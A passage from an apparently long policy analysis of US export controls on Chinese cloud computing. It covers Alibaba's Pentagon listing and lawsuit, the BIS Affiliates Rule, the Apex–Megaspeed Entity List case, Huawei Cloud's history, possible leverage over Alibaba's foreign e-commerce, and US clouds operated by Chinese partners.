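The Pentagon added Alibaba to its 1260H list on 8 June 2026, along with the search company Baidu and the carmaker BYD. In November 2025, Alibaba had predicted that a listing would not affect its business because it sold nothing to the US military, but it had not considered the effect on its lobbyists.

A new law bars the Pentagon from doing business with companies whose lobbyists also work for a listed firm. Lobbying firms had to choose between Alibaba and American defence contractors, and all of Alibaba's registered lobbyists, more than two dozen, withdrew, according to Engadget's *Alibaba gets a reprieve from US Chinese military ban*.

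Alibaba sued the same month. It denied any military ties and said the lobbying restriction violated its constitutional rights to free speech and to petition the government. In July Judge Eumi Lee temporarily barred the Pentagon from applying the restriction to Alibaba. The Pentagon had agreed to a short pause while the court considered the matter, though it maintained that the restriction was constitutional.

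On 26 October the judge issued a preliminary injunction that stops the restriction from applying to Alibaba until the court orders otherwise. She found that Alibaba was likely to win on this point and had lost opportunities to put its case to Congress and the government (Fakti.bg, *Alibaba wins legal battle against Pentagon*, 2026). She left Alibaba on the list because the court must first examine the evidence the Pentagon used. Two BYD subsidiaries have brought a similar case over lobbyists.

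The ruling helps Alibaba fight future restrictions, including any on its cloud, but it does not weaken the government's power over chips. The dispute also concerns only Alibaba's presence in Washington. Losing its lobbyists harmed the company but did not take customers or chips away from its data centres in Asia.

### The Affiliates Rule

A large Chinese cloud provider operates through dozens of separate companies, and an Entity List entry traditionally covered only the company it named. An exporter could lawfully supply a listed company's unlisted subsidiary if it was legally distinct and was not buying for its parent, so BIS had to keep adding subsidiaries to the list. It listed Inspur, China's largest server maker, in 2023, but did not add six of its subsidiaries, one of them in Taiwan, until March 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *US expands China trade blacklist, closes subsidiary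 loopholes*.

BIS published the Affiliates Rule on 30 September 2025 to end this practice. The rule in the Federal Register (2025) automatically extends a listing to any foreign company in which listed parties own at least 50 per cent. BIS modelled the test on the Treasury's treatment of companies under blocking sanctions. National Law Review's *BIS’s 50% Rule* (2026) explains that stakes add up and that the test measures ownership, not control. It gives these results:

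| Who owns the company | Does the parent's listing extend to it? |
|---|---|
| One listed firm owns 60% | Yes |
| Two listed firms own 30% and 20% | Yes |
| A listed firm owns 50% of a holding company, which owns 50% of this one | Yes |
| A listed firm owns 49% and chooses the directors | Not automatically |
| A listed firm owns 100%, but the company is American | No |

In the third case, the listed firm's effective share is only 25 per cent (0.5 × 0.5), but the holding company is also covered, so its full 50 per cent stake counts.

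The rule was in force for about six weeks before the United States suspended it for a year under the trade truce with China. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) recounts that on that day BIS published an extension through 10 January 2027, the date to which the two governments had extended the truce. The rule will return automatically after that date unless BIS acts again. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) notes that BIS has not said whether it will change the rule first.

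If BIS listed Alibaba's parent company, Alibaba Group Holding, while the rule was in force, every foreign company in which the group held at least half the shares, including its cloud subsidiaries and online shops, would need licences for US-controlled goods. But a listing does not extend to the listed company's owners or to their other subsidiaries. Listing Apex therefore does not cover Alibaba, or another Singapore company that Alibaba owns through a different subsidiary. Being on the Pentagon's list does not trigger the rule.

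### Apex and Megaspeed

Alibaba set up Apex Enterprise Solutions in Singapore in July 2023. The Straits Times' *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks* traces Apex's ownership through a Cayman Islands company, Cloud Intelligence, to Alibaba Group Holding. Apex obtained computing power in Southeast Asia for Alibaba's AI work, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Yeni Şafak's *US adds 7 firms, including Alibaba-owned company, to export blacklist*.

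Much of that capacity came from Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company founded in late 2023. Bloomberg reconstructed the early stages from company and customs records. On 8 January 2024 Apex and Megaspeed signed a service agreement, which a person close to Alibaba said was meant to rent AI computing power to the group. On 18 June Apex prepaid up to nearly $474 million. Megaspeed's recorded imports of Nvidia chips began within a week of that date, with 60 server units arriving in Indonesia and 30 servers in Malaysia. It went on to buy about $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, more than any other buyer in Southeast Asia.

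The prepayment solved a problem for a new company with little money. Megaspeed's purchases came to more than a thousand times the cash it held in its first year, and companies of this type usually wait for a guaranteed customer before they buy chips. In total, Apex paid about $4.2 billion in advance to Megaspeed and other firms, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters. At Tencent's price in Japan of $80,000 a chip, that would rent 52,500 Blackwell chips:

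$4.2 billion ÷ $80,000 = 52,500

This is only a rough indication of scale, because Apex may have prepaid only part of the price and the contracts may cover older chips or different periods.

Apex received security in return, but reports differ on what it was. Bloomberg reports that it was shares in Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary; The Straits Times, that it was computer equipment and intellectual property; and the Financial Times, that it was Speedmatrix's entire business. Speedmatrix had assets of about $2.1 billion at the end of 2024. IBTimes UK's *Alibaba's AI Boom Meets NVIDIA Scandal* (2026) treats the secured deal as a loan separate from the $4.2 billion in prepayments.

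US authorities had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024 because they suspected it of diverting chips to China, and Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The investigation became a political problem in November 2026. On 13 November the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, complained publicly that the Commerce Department had not yet listed the company. Ten days later BIS listed Megaspeed, Apex and five others: Megaspeed's owner Swiftdata, its Thai subsidiary, Speedmatrix, MSFusion and PT Megaspeed International.

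The last two names show why BIS cannot rely on an ownership rule alone. MSFusion denies that Megaspeed owns any of its shares, and if that is true, the Affiliates Rule would not cover MSFusion through Megaspeed. BIS listed PT Megaspeed International under Malaysia, but Malaysia's trade ministry said the company was not Malaysian. "PT" is the usual prefix for Indonesian companies, so the listed address may be wrong.

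The Affiliates Rule would also miss Aivres, one of Megaspeed's suppliers, because the rule applies only to foreign companies. Aivres has links to Inspur but is American. Fakti.bg's *Reuters* (2026) relays the news agency's finding that Megaspeed's internal records for 2024 and 2025 covered $13.3 billion in deals, some of them with Aivres. The report adds that the records do not prove that all the chips went to China or that anyone used them illegally.

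### The "significant risk" standard

BIS found a "significant risk" that the seven companies were or could become involved in diverting advanced chips to unauthorised users or uses. It did not claim that Apex had smuggled chips. Alibaba called the listing "erroneous because Apex has never diverted advanced computing chips subject to US export restrictions", and promised to use all legal avenues to challenge it. Even if Alibaba is right about the past, that does not disprove a finding about future risk.

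A Chinese industry analyst, Ma Jihua, complained in Global Times that the United States was punishing presumed risks instead of proven violations. The same complaint would apply to most Entity List decisions. BIS acts on risk, a lower standard than proof of a violation, because it usually cannot recover chips once they reach a forbidden user. That standard is reasonable for a preventive measure, but it makes the evidence more important because a company cannot easily prove that it will never do something. BIS published no specific violation by Apex, and Bloomberg found it unclear which findings led to the listing.

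One possible basis is BIS's view that its October 2023 rule already covered chips that a Chinese company bought indirectly. Alibaba's money arrived just as Megaspeed began importing chips, so BIS could argue that Apex was an indirect purchaser. Alibaba would reply that it paid a deposit on a service, as tenants commonly do. The question matters well beyond this case because many data centres in Southeast Asia have used tenants' commitments to finance their chips.

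### What a listing changes for a company that rents

Apex has a Chinese parent, so it needed a licence to buy Nvidia's best chips even before its listing. National Law Review's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* (2026) reports that BIS had confirmed in May 2026 that this requirement was still in force. The listing extends the requirement to everything else covered by US export law, but Apex's main business was renting.

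| What Apex might do | Before the listing | After the listing |
|---|---|---|
| Buy advanced chips | Needs a licence | Needs a licence, which BIS presumes it will refuse |
| Buy ordinary US-controlled servers or software | Often needs no licence | Needs a licence, which BIS presumes it will refuse |
| Rent installed chips from an unlisted company | No Entity List restriction | No direct ban, as long as no controlled item goes to Apex |
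| Take over a borrower's ordinary US-controlled equipment | Often needs no licence | Needs a licence, which BIS presumes it will refuse |

The remote-access rule took effect four days before the listing and restricts large rentals far more directly than the listing does. Alibaba could also set up another Singapore company to sign new contracts. An exporter that knew the new company was acting for Apex would still need a licence, but the listing does not stop Alibaba from renting through a subsidiary unrelated to Apex.

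The listing may do more damage to the security that Apex holds. If Speedmatrix cannot provide the promised computing power, Apex might want to take its machines. But transferring them to Apex, a listed company, would require a licence that BIS would probably refuse. Apex could try to have them sold and take the money, but any buyer would know that the seller was desperate. In the earlier model of compliance, money paid in advance adds to a company's potential foreign loss (L). Alibaba could lose billions of dollars in Southeast Asia even if it owns few of the chips it uses there.

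Listing the landlord also hurts the tenant. The chips in Megaspeed's data centres keep running, but the company now needs licences for new chips, US-controlled spare parts and other equipment. Suppose it has 10,000 chips, 5 per cent of them fail each year, and it can't replace any. After three years it would still have about 8,600:

10,000 × 0.95³ ≈ 8,574

The cluster would therefore lose capacity slowly, though it would fall behind much faster as competitors installed newer chips.

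Chris McGuire, a former White House official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that the listing has essentially no effect on Megaspeed's purchases, even of new chips. Most Nvidia chips are made in Taiwan, and BIS did not attach "Footnote 4", a label that extends US controls to more foreign-made goods bound for the listed company. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* disagrees, because a separate rule already covers advanced Nvidia and AMD chips wherever they are made. The second view is more convincing for advanced chips, but without Footnote 4, Megaspeed may still be able to buy some less powerful foreign-made chips and network equipment.

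Pressure from other governments and lenders may matter more than these technical rules. Malaysia's trade ministry said it would advise data centres not to serve the seven companies, which could stop machines that a US listing leaves running. Bloomberg reports that lenders are also reconsidering loans to data centres in the region. Even if a loan to Apex's next landlord is legal, a bank may decide that a blacklisted tenant can't be relied on to pay rent.

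### Alibaba since the listing

On 19 November, before the listing, a shareholder filed a proposed class action in New York, arguing that Alibaba had understated its export-control risks and left out important information about Megaspeed. The court has not yet decided whether the case can proceed on behalf of other shareholders. By 4 December Alibaba's American shares were trading at about $85, less than half their high for the year, partly because of a general fall in technology shares.

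Alibaba's revenue from AI cloud and computing services rose 53 per cent to 61 billion yuan in the quarter to September 2026. These figures predate both the remote-access rule and the listing, so they do not show whether either has hurt the company.

Alibaba is moving part of its 2027 chip budget to Chinese suppliers, including its own chip unit, T-Head. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, wants to train all of its AI on Chinese chips by 2027, but analysts warn that Chinese factories cannot yet make enough. The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba-owned company in setback to AI ambitions* reports that the company is relying on better chips of its own to limit the long-term damage. The remote-access rule is probably the main reason for the move to Chinese chips, because it affects all of Alibaba's large rentals, whichever subsidiary signs the contract.

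### Huawei Cloud since 2019

The United States has already listed a Chinese provider's foreign cloud subsidiaries by name in the case of Huawei, which has run longer than Apex's and is much larger in scale. BIS listed Huawei's parent company and 68 affiliates in May 2019. In August 2020 it added 38 more, including Huawei Cloud companies in Singapore, Thailand, South Africa, Brazil, Mexico and several European countries.

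The listings did not stop Huawei Cloud from expanding abroad. It opened regions in Indonesia in 2022, Saudi Arabia in 2023 and Egypt in 2024. By its own count, it had 33 regions at the end of 2024, including those in China, up from 23 in 2019. Researchers at CSIS counted 70 deals for cloud infrastructure and digital government services between Huawei and public bodies in 41 countries up to April 2021, though some predated the first listing. Many of the customers were in Africa and Asia.

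The Entity List did not forbid these governments from buying from Huawei. A ministry does not need Nvidia's latest chips to store tax records or run a website, and Huawei could offer its own Kunpeng processors, open-source software, local engineers and often Chinese financing. Countries that trusted the United States more than China may have avoided Huawei, but many had reasons to do so even without a blacklist.

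Huawei lost more as a manufacturer than as a cloud provider. In 2020 the United States extended its controls to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with American technology, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC stopped supplying it that September. In 2021 Huawei sold its business in servers with Intel-type processors because it could not get enough chips. Its total revenue fell by 29 per cent that year, mostly because of its phone business, and in 2024 was still slightly below the 2020 level. Revenue from external cloud customers, including those in China, still grew by 8.5 per cent in 2024, to 38.5 billion yuan (about $5.3 billion).

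Huawei had a much harder time with AI chips. TSMC had made its first powerful Ascend chips, and Huawei later had to rely on SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer with less advanced equipment. Huawei also obtained a large number of TSMC-made parts through an intermediary, which shows both that a listing can be evaded and that Huawei still needed foreign factories. In June 2025 the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year and that most or all would go to customers in China. That leaves few chips for Huawei's cloud regions abroad.

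BIS has also tried to discourage foreign customers from using Huawei's Ascend chips. In May 2025 it warned that anyone who used them without authorisation might violate US export controls, because Huawei had probably designed or made them with American technology. A Malaysian company could therefore face legal risk even if it rented the chips from Huawei and bought nothing from the United States.

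Simultaneous restrictions on Huawei's telecoms equipment by several Western governments and strong support from Beijing also contributed to these results. Huawei was better prepared than most cloud providers because it already designed its own chips before 2019. Alibaba has a chip unit too, but it has relied heavily on rented Nvidia chips and has many more foreign shareholders. A full Entity List designation would probably leave Alibaba with most of its ordinary cloud customers in Southeast Asia, as Huawei's did, but make it very hard to equip new AI data centres there until Chinese factories can produce more chips.

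## Pressure on e-commerce businesses under the same owner

Blacklisting Apex, the Singapore subsidiary that rented chips for Alibaba, did not restrict the group's foreign e-commerce businesses. Alibaba owns AliExpress, which sells mostly Chinese goods to shoppers in other countries; Lazada, a marketplace in Southeast Asia; and Trendyol, the leading marketplace in Turkey. If Alibaba's cloud arm earns little abroad and these businesses earn a lot, a government could threaten them to make the cloud arm give up a forbidden customer or rental. A government could threaten ByteDance in the same way through TikTok. In the earlier model of compliance, this threat increases the foreign loss (L) that the owner risks.

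### What the shops and the clouds earn

Alibaba's *Fiscal Year 2026 Annual Report* (2026) gives these figures for the year to March 2026. Profit here means operating profit before amortisation and some unusual items.

| Business | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| Shops and delivery in China | 554.2bn yuan ($80.3bn) | 107.5bn yuan ($15.6bn) |
| International e-commerce | 144.2bn yuan ($20.9bn) | Loss of 2.1bn yuan ($0.3bn) |
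| Cloud | 158.1bn yuan ($22.9bn) | 14.3bn yuan ($2.1bn) |

The foreign e-commerce businesses have substantial revenue but no profit. AliExpress, Lazada, Trendyol and some smaller retail sites brought in $17.1 billion of the international total, and the wholesale site Alibaba.com brought in the other $3.8 billion. The report does not give profit by site. The domestic business made more profit than the whole group, because several other units lost money.

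The foreign shops are improving. They had lost 15.1 billion yuan the year before, but according to Alibaba's *Announcement of the June Quarter 2026 Results* (2026), AliExpress made an operating profit in the June 2026 quarter. Alibaba still described its international e-commerce as loss-making in the September quarter. It has also merged the foreign and domestic shops into one reporting unit, so outsiders can no longer see what the foreign ones earn. Asianet Newsable's *BABA Stock Edges Lower Premarket After Q2 Earnings* reports that the merged unit made 38.85 billion yuan that quarter, and Exame's *A Alibaba descobriu onde a IA dá dinheiro* (2026) reports that the cloud unit made 8.8 billion.

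These accounts do not divide cloud revenue between China and other countries. If a tenth of it came from abroad, that would be $2.3 billion, about a ninth of the foreign shops' revenue. The argument for threatening the foreign shops because they are the larger business therefore holds for Alibaba's revenue but not for its profit.

Amazon, by contrast, makes most of its profit from its cloud business. In 2025 AWS had revenue of $129 billion and an operating profit of $46 billion, more than half the company's total. Amazon's shops outside North America had higher sales, $162 billion, but an operating profit of only about $5 billion. A foreign government that wanted to hurt Amazon would therefore do better to threaten the cloud business itself. Amazon also has little retail business in China for the government there to threaten, since it closed its marketplace for local Chinese sellers in 2019.

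ByteDance fits the idea best. It is private and publishes no full accounts, but press reports put its 2024 revenue at about $155 billion, including $39 billion from outside China, mostly through TikTok. They put revenue at its cloud unit, Volcano Engine, at very roughly $1.5 billion, nearly all of it in China. ByteDance's foreign revenue was therefore about 25 times the cloud unit's total revenue. ByteDance also trains its models on chips in Southeast Asia, so it has a reason to break a compute restriction there as well as a large foreign business to lose.

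### How much a government could put at risk

The answer for Alibaba depends heavily on what one counts. The table uses the figures above, but the 5 per cent margin and the sale price are guesses.

| What Alibaba could lose | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| This year's profit from all its foreign shops | Result for the year to March 2026 | Nothing; it would save $0.3bn |
| Future profit from them | 5% of $20.9bn | $1.0bn a year |
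| Their value in a sale | Half a year's revenue | $10.5bn |
| The largest possible fine under EU platform law | 6% of group revenue of $148.4bn | $8.9bn |

No single government could destroy the full $10.5 billion assumed value of Alibaba's foreign shops. If a quarter of it depends on the European Union, the EU could threaten about $2.6 billion by closing its market. With a 30 per cent chance of punishment, the expected loss is about $0.8 billion. That may be enough to make Alibaba give up one rental, but it would not make the company give up competing in AI. Alibaba's capital expenditure was 67.7 billion yuan in the June quarter. *Alibaba tops revenue estimates on AI cloud growth*, in The Straits Times, reports another 50.5 billion yuan in the September quarter. The total is about $17.5 billion in six months, much of it for AI and cloud infrastructure, and at that rate Alibaba spends $10.5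 billion in less than four months.

ByteDance has more to lose. A 10 per cent profit margin on its $39 billion of foreign revenue would be $3.9 billion a year, and a buyer would probably pay many times that for the business.

The governments with the most leverage over Alibaba's foreign e-commerce businesses are also not the ones that most want to restrict Chinese computing power. The United States wants to deny chips to Alibaba, but Lazada's customers are in Southeast Asia and Trendyol's are mostly in Turkey. Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand could act against both Lazada and the data centres on their soil, but so far they have earned money from the rentals.

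### Customs rules for small parcels

A government can make buying from AliExpress more expensive by taxing its parcels. Until 2025 the United States let in packages worth up to $800 duty-free, and about 1.4 billion of them arrived in the 2024 fiscal year, most from China. President Trump ended the exemption for China and Hong Kong on 2 May 2025 and for all other countries that August. He used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, arguing that smugglers were sending fentanyl and its ingredients in small parcels. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that the act does not authorise tariffs, but the administration kept the exemption suspended. Congress had already voted to repeal it from July 2027.

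Sellers adapted within weeks. Temu, a Chinese rival of AliExpress, stopped shipping goods directly from China to American customers and sold them from warehouses in the United States instead. Alibaba says trade restrictions have hurt its cross-border business and may force it to move faster to "local-to-local" fulfilment, in which goods are already in the customer's country when ordered. It warns that this would cost more. But losing the American exemption evidently did not cripple AliExpress, which reached its operating profit more than a year after the exemption ended, partly by cutting logistics costs.

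The European Union began charging €3 on imported parcels worth less than €150 on 1 July 2026. The charge adds 30 per cent to a €10 order but only 3 per cent to a €100 one. A government could set a much higher charge, but customs law usually taxes goods by type, value and origin, not by which company's website sold them. To punish Alibaba for its use of chips, a customs authority would have to tax Temu and thousands of small Chinese exporters as well. Alibaba also could not get the charge lifted by changing its own conduct.

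A company that avoids parcel duties by keeping stock in warehouses in Poland or Texas becomes more exposed to every other measure, because it then has goods and leases that the government there can reach.

### Platform law and the AliExpress fine

The EU's Digital Services Act singles out companies with large platforms. Platforms with more than 45 million users in the Union must assess and reduce the risks they create, and the European Commission can fine them up to 6 per cent of worldwide annual revenue. The Commission can add daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily revenue, which would be about $20 million a day for the whole Alibaba group.

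AliExpress received the largest fine so far under the act, €550 million ($628 million), on 20 July 2026. *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine* (Jahangir, 2026) compares it with fines of €200 million for Temu in May and €120 million for X in December 2025. The Irish Times' *European Commission fines AliExpress €550m* (2026) places it within a wider crackdown on Chinese shopping platforms. The fine was twice the annual loss of Alibaba's international business, but 0.4 per cent of the group's revenue and 7 per cent of the possible maximum. 444's *Óriásbüntetést kapott az AliExpress az illegális termékek miatt* (2026) reports that the Commission treated the law's newness as a mitigating factor.

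The EU's grounds for fining AliExpress all concern shopping. *EU fines AliExpress $628M for failing to curb illegal products* (Pala, 2026) lists too few human moderators, weak action against traders who repeatedly sold banned goods, and recommendation and advertising systems that kept promoting illegal products. AliExpress called the decision disproportionate.

The case moved so slowly that a company could have finished many training runs while it was under way. The Commission opened it in March 2024, accepted binding commitments on some points in June 2025, and imposed the fine 28 months after the opening. AliExpress then had until 20 October 2026 to submit a plan for putting things right. According to Income Magazine's *Comisia Europeană a amendat AliExpress cu 550 de milioane euro*, a board of national regulators then has a month to comment and the Commission another month to decide. If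 AliExpress used all its time, the decision is due around 20 December.

The proceedings led AliExpress to make commitments more than a year before it had to pay anything. That suggests a large market can influence how Alibaba runs its shops, but it is much weaker evidence that Alibaba would protect those shops by changing how it trains AI models.

### App bans and payment restrictions

Blocking an app is faster. On 29 June 2020, two weeks after a border clash with Chinese troops killed 20 Indian soldiers, India blocked 59 Chinese apps, including TikTok and Alibaba's UC Browser. By November it had blocked 267, including AliExpress. India used section 69A of its Information Technology Act, which lets the government block online content for reasons such as national security and public order. In an emergency, the government can block content before hearing from the company.

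TikTok lost about 200 million users in India, and Instagram and YouTube quickly took over that audience with short-video services. Chinese press reports said that ByteDance expected to lose as much as $6 billion, and in early 2021 it dismissed most of its Indian staff. India did serious harm to ByteDance but made no demand that the company could meet, because ByteDance does not control the Chinese army. India and China did not reach an agreement on patrols along the disputed border until October 2024, after long military and diplomatic talks, and nothing suggests that the bans decided the matter. Alibaba's cloud region in Mumbai stayed open after the bans until Alibaba itself closed it in 2024, when it moved investment to Southeast Asia and Mexico.

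ByteDance restructured its Indonesian shopping business to meet a government demand. In September 2023 Indonesia banned social media apps from processing purchases, and TikTok closed its Indonesian shop on 4 October. Two months later ByteDance agreed to take control of Tokopedia, a large Indonesian marketplace, and to invest more than $1.5 billion in it over time. The shop reopened on 12 December. The ban concerned only shopping and was meant to protect local traders, but ByteDance's response shows how quickly it will restructure to keep a large market. Indonesia also hosts the Nvidia chips that INF Tech rents.

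A government can stop customers from paying through an app without taking the app offline. In January 2021 President Trump ordered a ban on transactions with Alipay and seven other Chinese apps, again under emergency powers, but President Biden revoked the order that June before the ban took effect. Alibaba owns 33 per cent of Ant Group, which owns Alipay, and received 3.3 billion yuan (about $0.5 billion) in dividends from Ant in the year to March 2026. Ant earned most of that money in China, so a foreign ban on Alipay would directly cost Alibaba little. Forbidding banks and card companies to handle payments to AliExpress would hurt Alibaba far more, but would generally require sanctions or a finding that AliExpress had broken financial law.

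### Forced sale and the TikTok law

Congress passed the TikTok divestiture law in April 2024, after courts had blocked an attempt to ban the app by executive order. The law gave ByteDance until 19 January 2025 to sell TikTok's American business. If it did not, app stores and hosting companies that kept serving TikTok would face fines of up to $5,000 for each user:

170 million users × $5,000 = $850 billion

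No American company would risk the law's penalties for a customer. Apple and Google removed TikTok from their stores when the deadline for its sale came, and the app was unavailable to Americans for about half a day. Mr Trump then took office and postponed enforcement several times. The sale closed on 22 January 2026, 21 months after the law passed. A new joint venture, in which Oracle and other investors hold most of the shares, took over Americans' data and the recommendation system. ByteDance kept 19.9 per cent of the venture, as well as the advertising and e-commerce business.

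The forced sale of TikTok is the strongest precedent for pressure on a Chinese group's foreign business. It ended in a compromise that changed who controls the app but let ByteDance keep much of the income. The deal placed no limits on ByteDance's chips, and the company went on training models in Southeast Asia. As with Grindr, the sale used up some American leverage, though the United States could still threaten ByteDance's income from advertising and shopping.

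### Use against computing power

No government is publicly known to have used parcel duties, platform law, an app ban, payment restrictions or a forced sale to enforce a compute restriction. Past uses of these measures concerned unsafe goods, personal data, lost customs revenue, local traders and a border dispute. The US remote-access rule even protects e-commerce businesses by exempting retailers' recommendation systems from its limit on chips.

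The Pentagon has come closest to treating a Chinese group's businesses as one, by putting the whole Alibaba group on its list of Chinese military companies. Global Voices' *Alibaba sues Pentagon to denounce being classified as a Chinese military affiliate* (2026) describes the evidence the Pentagon gave the court, which covers censorship tools on Alibaba's consumer platforms, state-held "golden shares" in its video business and a former mapping venture with an arms maker, as well as its data centres. However, the Pentagon did not offer to take Alibaba off the list in return for any limit on its computing power.

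### Is there a legal link between parcels and chips?

Most of these laws don't let regulators penalize an e-commerce business for what another company under the same owner does. The European Commission can fine AliExpress for selling dangerous toys, but not because another Alibaba subsidiary rents chips in Johor. If the Commission opened a toy case to influence the chip rental, Alibaba could ask the EU's courts to annul the decision for misuse of powers, which means using a legal power for a purpose other than the one it exists for. Alibaba would have to prove the motive, but an official's open threat would be proof. The Commission also can't block access to AliExpress on its own. It has to go through a national authority and a court, and only for continuing, serious harm that involves a crime threatening someone's life or safety.

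American courts would ask a similar question about an app. The Supreme Court upheld the TikTok law because it directly addressed the danger Congress had named, a foreign adversary's access to the data of 170 million Americans. A law that closed TikTok because ByteDance rented too many chips in Malaysia would be much harder to defend, since it would restrict the same users' speech for a reason unrelated to the app. An online shop has less free-speech protection.

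Apex's immediate owner is Alibaba's cloud holding company, so the corporate structure does not link Lazada to Apex's contracts. Apex has its registered address in a Singapore building that Alibaba and Lazada lease, according to The Straits Times, but sharing a building does not make Lazada responsible for those contracts.

Blocking sanctions would avoid the problem, because they apply to an owner and everything it controls. If the US Treasury sanctioned Alibaba's parent company for breaking a compute restriction, AliExpress would automatically lose its American payments and suppliers. But the sanctions would also hurt the company's American shareholders, which makes this threat even less credible than a threat to sanction a single developer.

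### Trade law

World Trade Organization rules generally forbid members from treating one member's goods worse than another's or banning imports outright. China could challenge a special duty on AliExpress parcels, and other members' commitments on services might also cover an app or a marketplace. The government that imposed the restriction would invoke the exception for essential security interests. In a 2019 ruling on Russia's transit restrictions, a WTO panel held that it could review such claims, and that a state using the exception must act in good faith and during a war or other emergency in international relations. The United States rejects the view that panels can review these claims.

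This limits some governments more than others. The WTO's appeals body has had too few judges to hear cases since December 2019, so a losing government can often block a ruling by appealing it. The European Union and China have joined a substitute appeals arrangement and care more about losing a case. The United States has not joined and has ignored rulings against it.

### Harm to local buyers and sellers

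AliExpress had 193 million European users in the year before its fine. Henna Virkkunen of the European Commission said that one in five Europeans shops at AliExpress, Temu or the clothing seller Shein at least once a month. A government that closed one of these sites over a chip rental would raise prices for many people, especially poorer households, and most of those affected would never have heard of the rental.

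Local sellers would suffer too. Lazada and Trendyol carry the goods of many small domestic firms, and Alibaba says local products make up a fast-growing share of AliExpress's sales. Competing platforms would gain. When India banned TikTok, its video makers lost their audience overnight, though many rebuilt it on Instagram. Indonesia's closure of TikTok Shop lasted only ten weeks. Fines harm users less than bans do, so a government would probably start with fines.

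### Separating the businesses

An owner can sell the business that a government threatens. Alibaba agreed in May 2025 to sell 85 per cent of Trendyol GO, a Turkish delivery service, for about $700 million and completed the sale within the financial year. AliExpress, Lazada and Trendyol already have separate brands and staff, and none of them makes so much money that Alibaba would find it hard to give up.

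Separating the cloud unit is more difficult. In 2023 Alibaba planned to list it as an independent company, but cancelled the plan that November because US chip controls had made the unit's future too uncertain. Alibaba is now preparing a separate listing for its chip designer, T-Head, which filed confidentially in Hong Kong in November 2026. The listing alone would not protect T-Head from a threat to the group, since Alibaba could keep control of it.

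Alibaba's latest reorganisation joined its foreign e-commerce businesses more closely to its domestic ones, which makes the foreign businesses harder to sell. But it also put the cloud business and T-Head together in a separate unit, which should make that unit easier to separate from the rest of the company.

### Unrelated pressure is common in sanctions

Supporters can answer that governments often penalise one activity to win concessions on an unrelated one, as they would by putting pressure on a company's parcel business to enforce limits on chips. In August 2018 the United States doubled its tariff on Turkish steel to 50 per cent during a dispute over Andrew Brunson, an American pastor whom Turkey was holding. Turkey released him two months later, after its currency had fallen sharply. In January 2025 Mr Trump threatened Colombia with tariffs because it had refused military flights carrying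 deported migrants, and Colombia gave way within a day.

The Turkish case also shows that courts may tolerate unrelated pressure. An importer challenged the doubled tariff and won in 2020, but an appeals court reversed the decision the next year. A law let the president adjust steel imports for national security, and the judges accepted that he had used it for that purpose. The reply therefore refutes the claim that unrelated pressure is improper in itself, but the European Commission still lacks the power to apply it.

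In both cases the target could meet the demand without giving up much. Turkey had to free one man, and Colombia had to let some aircraft land. Alibaba would have to slow the business it regards as its future to protect shops that barely break even. A narrow demand, such as ending one rental or letting an inspector see one customer's records, is much more likely to succeed than an order to stop training large models abroad.

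A government could also create the missing legal link in advance, with a law that makes compliance with an agreed compute limit a condition for owning a very large shopping or video platform. Bank regulators in the European Union and Britain already examine anyone who wants to buy 10 per cent or more of a bank, including the buyer's reputation and conduct elsewhere. Courts would accept such a condition more easily than a sudden investigation into toys, and the owner would know beforehand what it could lose. The condition would probably have to apply to Amazon as well as Alibaba to survive a challenge under trade law.

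## US clouds run by local partners in China

Amazon's AWS has cloud regions in Beijing and Ningxia, and Microsoft's Azure has several in northern and eastern China. Chinese law requires a locally licensed company to run these regions, so Amazon and Microsoft supply the technology and earn a fee. The regions carry American brands and run American software, but the US government has much less power over them than over American-run regions in Frankfurt or Singapore.

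### The licence that foreign firms could not get

A company that sells cloud services in mainland China needs a value-added telecoms licence from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The law did not mention cloud services until December 2015, when the ministry added "internet resource collaboration services" to its telecoms catalogue as a kind of data-centre service. Milner, Sun and McKenzie (2017) explain in *China Looks to Tighten the Regulation of Cloud Services* that a company could hold a data-centre licence only if foreigners owned at most 50 per cent of it. In practice, even joint ventures were shut out. The three lawyers knew of no case in which the ministry had given such a licence to a company with foreign investors.

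American firms therefore worked through Chinese licence holders. The American firm lent its brand and technology to a local operator, kept some control over the service by contract, and earned licence, rental or consulting fees. Customers could hardly tell the service from the one the same firm offered in other countries.

In November 2016 the ministry published draft rules to limit these partnerships. The rules would have barred the foreign partner from signing contracts with users, selling the service under its own brand alone, or illegally receiving users' personal information. They would also have barred the operator from leasing out its licence, which Milner and colleagues read as a threat to arrangements in which the Chinese company was little more than a front. The operator would have had to give users and the ministry three months' notice before ending a service.

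The ministry seems never to have finalised the draft, but in January 2017 it began a campaign against companies that sold data-centre services without a licence or sublet other companies' capacity. AWS reorganised its Chinese business later that year.

Beijing wanted these rules mainly for censorship and data security, but they also affect who can enforce a limit on computing power. A foreign firm cannot easily cut off a customer if it has no contract with that customer and cannot see the customer's data.

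Since April 2024 the ministry has allowed full foreign ownership of data-centre companies in pilot zones in Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen and Hainan. Cloud computing counts as a data-centre service, so on paper this opens the cloud market to foreign firms. The company and its equipment must be in the same zone, which rules out AWS's Ningxia region. The ministry approved the first 13 foreign-invested companies in early 2025, for various telecoms services. AWS and Microsoft still name their Chinese partners as operators, and neither has announced plans to replace them.

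If AWS took over its Beijing region from its Chinese partner, the US and Chinese governments would both gain power over its operations there. The US government could order AWS to close a Chinese customer's account, as it can elsewhere. The Chinese government could seize AWS's servers or revoke its licence, whereas today those measures would punish a Chinese company. AWS may therefore prefer the present arrangement even where the law no longer requires it.

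### Who owns and runs what

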